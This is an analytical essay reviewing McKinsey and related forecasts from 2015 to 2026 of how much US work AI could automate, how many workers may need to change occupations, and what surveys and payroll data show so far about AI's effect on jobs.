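Generative AI removed much of the language obstacle that Chui and his co-authors had identified in 2015. In June 2023, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, which Chui co-wrote, estimated that technology could take over activities that fill 60 to 70 percent of employees' time, up from an earlier estimate of about half. Work that depends on understanding language takes up a quarter of all working time, much of it in well-paid jobs that require a degree.

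The same 2023 report also moved up the estimate of when employers would automate half of today's activities. The new midpoint was about 2045, in a range from 2030 to 2060. The 2017 midpoint was 2055, though 2045 was well within the range Chui gave then.

A month later, *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2023), with Chui fifth of seven authors, projected that employers would automate 29.5 percent of US working hours by 2030, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI. These are midpoints, and a footnote gives the range around the higher one as 3.7 to 55.3 percent, which is wide enough to include both very little automation and the automation of more than half of working hours.

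They also expected 12 million more occupational transitions by 2030, a total that could be 25 percent higher than MGI had projected in early 2021. Generative AI explains only part of this, because the estimate also accounts for online shopping and federal infrastructure spending. The measure is broader than the one from 2017, since it now counts an administrative assistant who becomes an office manager, although both jobs are in office support.

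Professional work is the most exposed to generative AI, yet almost ten million of the 12 million forecast transitions were in food service, customer service and sales, office support, and production. Workers in the lowest-paid jobs would be up to 14 times more likely to need a new occupation than those in the highest-paid. Ellingrud and colleagues made the bold prediction that AI would change how lawyers, engineers and designers work without eliminating many of their jobs.

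Chui repeated his position in August 2023 in a short Fortune article, *Will generative A.I. be good for U.S. workers?* Chui, Ellingrud and Padhi (2023) wrote that AI would change health care, technical and professional jobs and that the number of jobs in all three groups would probably grow through 2030. They called their optimistic scenario plausible but "far from guaranteed", which is close to what Chui had said in 2017.

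The article also links growth to redeployment more closely than before. It estimates that generative AI could add 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, but only if the hours it saves go to other useful work. By that reasoning, a failed transition hurts displaced workers and also deprives the country of much of the growth that makes Chui enthusiastic about machines.

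The three authors cite the 8.6 million occupational shifts between 2019 and 2022, 50 percent more than in the previous three years, as evidence that workers can adapt. But many employers were desperate for staff at the time, and about ten million jobs were still vacant in April 2023. A waiter who leaves for a better job in a warehouse has a much easier time than a clerk whose job has disappeared. The authors also warn against assuming that the resilience will continue.

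### Why 57 percent was not a step back

In November 2025 Yee and colleagues, including Chui, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US working hours. That is below McKinsey's 2023 estimate of 60 to 70 percent, despite two years of rapid progress in AI. The lower figure is not a downward revision, because the two estimates cover different places and rest on different judgments about the technology.

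| Published | Technical automation potential | Whose work | Technology assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 45% | United States | Best of the day |
| January 2017 | About 50% | World | Existing |
| June 2023 | 60–70% | World | Existing, with generative AI |
| November 2025 | 57% | United States | Existing, cautious ("late") expert estimates |
| November 2025 | 65% | United States | Existing, generous ("early") expert estimates |

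An endnote to the 2025 report gives the worldwide figure under the early estimates as 60 to 70 percent, so the closest US equivalent is 65 percent. The 57 percent figure is the low end of the same assessment. The fairest comparison over time is between the two US studies, where the share rose from 45 percent to between 57 and 65 percent in ten years. That comparison is still loose because the researchers changed their methods between the studies. The newest figure is also already dated, since it describes the technology of 2024.

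About 65 percent of American working hours involve no physical work, and software could take over 44 of those 65 points. Robots could take over only 13 of the 35 points that involve physical work, which brings the total to 57 percent. Much of the remaining nonphysical work requires reading and responding to other people's feelings, which Chui and his co-authors had also marked as difficult in 2015. So language stopped being much of a barrier to automation within the decade, while emotional skills and manual dexterity mostly remained barriers.

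Yee and colleagues also found that more than 70 percent of the skills employers seek apply to both automatable and non-automatable work, and concluded that most skills will stay relevant. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the people who have those skills will stay employed, because a company that needs half as many accountants still needs accountants who can write clearly.

The report's most prominent economic figure, $2.9 trillion a year by 2030, is the total that people now earn for the hours of work that employers might automate under a middle scenario. It becomes a gain for the economy only if those people go on to produce something else. Yee and colleagues wrote that past technologies had eventually led to new jobs, but that it was not certain AI would do the same.

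### A net gain and 11 million moves

MGI returned to estimating job numbers in September 2026, in a paper Chui did not co-write. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation could reduce demand for American labor by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth creates demand for more than 40 million. Even so, about 11 million workers, or 7 percent of employees, might have to change occupation, with a range of six to 16 million.

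Rough arithmetic shows how both can be true. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) puts the gain at about 41 million jobs, which leaves a surplus of five million. If shrinking occupations lose a net 11 million jobs and the economy gains five million, growing occupations must add about 16 million. That is more than enough for the clerks, cashiers and drivers who have to move, but the new jobs are for nurses, builders and managers.

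Only one in seven of those workers, or about 1.6 million people, has what Ramírez and colleagues call a direct pathway, a move that takes little retraining and no pay cut. Almost half face large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials. Roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential, and Gioino reports that 76 percent cannot be done remotely. Much of the new work pays well, so people from the bottom of the pay scale would have to move up a long way to get it.

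About 770,000 people a year would have to switch to an entirely different field, 3.6 times the historical average. MGI cites the pandemic as reassurance, because about 788,000 people a year made such moves then without lasting damage. But that pace lasted three years, while employers were competing for workers. Under the new estimate, nearly the same pace would have to last a decade.

The 2023 estimate of 12 million transitions between 2022 and 2030 works out to 1.5 million a year, whereas 11 million over about ten years is 1.1 million a year. Gioino treats the two totals as similar, but the expected annual pace fell even though AI improved a great deal between the studies. Part of the reason may be that Ramírez and colleagues assume that automating work removes jobs at less than one for one.

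In 2017, MGI expected the American workforce to grow, which made Chui's argument from aging weak for the United States. Ramírez and colleagues now expect fewer American workers in 2035 than today. If they are right, the argument applies to the United States too.

The surplus is fragile. The researchers describe these numbers as model outputs and assume that AI will create jobs nobody can yet imagine. If such jobs make up more than about five million of the 41 million, there would be no surplus without them.

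### What has happened to jobs so far

Chui expected employers to be slow, and so far most have been. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, including Chui, is based on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Of the respondents from organizations using AI, 14 percent said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. Two-thirds reported little or no change, and 8 percent reported an increase. In the previous year's survey, 32 percent had expected a reduction. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded does not explain the gap between expectations and results.

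It is still weak evidence about employment. Respondents, many of them top executives, gave their own view of what AI had done. The percentages count respondents, so a firm that dismisses 20,000 people counts the same as one that dismisses 20. A company could also replace its trainees with fewer, more experienced hires and truthfully report little change. More respondents now expect cuts, with 39 percent predicting them in the coming year. They may be wrong, as last year's respondents were, or the cuts may be coming later than last year's respondents predicted.

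In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organization's profits, about the same as a year earlier. This result fits Chui's position less well, because his case for new jobs depends on somebody having the savings to spend. So far there is little sign of either mass job losses or the large savings that were supposed to pay for the new work.

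In his signed comment in the survey report, Chui writes that AI is not "too cheap to meter" for complex tasks such as programming. Providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. The price per token has fallen, but usage has grown faster. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. This fits Chui's earlier point that a machine has to be cheaper than the worker, although 60 percent of respondents expected to invest more over the next year.

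Radiology remains the favorite example of a job that survives when some of its tasks are automated. Yee and colleagues report that the number of American radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while using hundreds of AI models on images. However, demand for scans was rising throughout, and radiology is strictly licensed, which makes it a poor guide to what happens to office clerks.

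The evidence on young workers is more worrying. Yee and colleagues cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, even after the economists accounted for problems affecting whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. The economists cannot rule out every other cause, such as the end of a hiring boom at technology companies around the same time, but a general slump would not easily explain the difference between age groups.

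This finding fits Chui's method better than his forecasts. Breaking jobs into activities helps explain why the young suffer first, because junior programmers and analysts spend more of the week on the routine activities that AI does well. But he and his co-authors had expected technical and professional occupations to keep growing, and they said little about who would be hired into them. Chui's remedies are for people who have lost a job, so they don't cover graduates whom nobody hires, and those graduates don't appear in any count of displaced workers.

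Other evidence is less one-sided. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), an analysis of more than a billion online job advertisements, found the market splitting into two tracks, both at entry level and higher up. However, employers do not always hire the kind of worker they advertise for. On McKinsey's podcast *Inside the Strategy Room*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho called the results on wages "really mixed" but those on junior and senior hiring clear. He also described factories where new software reduced the hiring of office staff but increased the hiring of manual workers, because the machines could run more continuously. Chui predicts this kind of new demand, but it does little to help the office staff.

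Customer service should be among the first areas to lose jobs. Ellingrud and colleagues expected it to shrink, and Yee and colleagues think AI agents could eventually handle 80 to 90 percent of customer inquiries. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, the nearest category is service operations. Respondents in both years most often predicted cuts there and in supply chain management. Yet in every function, including those two, fewer respondents reported cuts in 2026 than had predicted them a year earlier. This fits Chui's view that adoption is slow. The survey does not test his warning about displaced workers, because it covered the size of the workforce and did not follow the people who left.

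### If AI can do the new work too

Everything so far concerns AI that does part of people's work. Chui's optimism is harder to defend if AI becomes able to do nearly all of it. Farmhands could move to factories because a tractor could not assemble a car. But if the system that replaces a payroll clerk can also learn whatever job the clerk retrains for, and do it for less, the clerk has no job to move to. Growth would still increase demand for goods and services, but people might not be the ones to provide them.

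The result depends on how much of the new work machines do. Suppose automation removes 100 jobs and the savings create 120 jobs' worth of new work. If machines do a tenth of the new work, 108 jobs are left for people, but if they do a third, only 80 are left. In this example, employment rises only if machines do less than a sixth of the new work.

Chui's first argument is that adoption takes time. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its software in the cloud, long after this became possible. Physical work is better protected still. Yee and colleagues put the price of an advanced humanoid robot at $150,000 to $500,000 and think it would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for wide use. Most such robots also run for only two to four hours on a charge. Engineers are working on all of these limits. Delay therefore helps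 a worker of 55, who may retire before the machines arrive, much more than a worker of 25.

The better reply is that people will still want some things from other people. Patients, students and customers often prefer a human, and somebody has to answer for a decision when it goes wrong. This could hold even if a machine did the work equally well, because the person is part of what the customer pays for. Nobody knows how much work this applies to. About a third of nonphysical hours, or a fifth of all working hours, now draw on social and emotional skills that are mostly beyond AI, but customers would probably accept a machine for some of that work if it were cheap and good enough.

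People could do only a small share of all work and still all have jobs if the economy grew enough. Schelstraete (2026), in *McKinsey x TechWolf on AI, agents, and the next decade of work*, reports this argument from Sven Smit, who wrote the 2025 report with Chui and others. Smit imagines an economy eight and a half times its present size in which machines do 80 percent of the work. If the amount of work grows in line with output, the remaining 20 percent would equal 1.7 times all the work people do today, and there would be a shortage of people.

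The sum is right, but the outcome depends heavily on whether the growth or the automation comes first. Chui and his co-authors thought automation might bring the United States growth of 3 to 4 percent a year at most. At that rate, an economy needs about 55 to 72 years to reach eight and a half times its size. McKinsey's midpoint for automating half of today's work is 2045. By then, 4 percent growth would have slightly more than doubled the economy, just enough to replace the lost half. At 3 percent, people would have about an eighth less work than now. A smaller workforce or shorter hours could absorb that reduction. So could a shift in spending toward work that people still do, if customers want enough of it and can pay.
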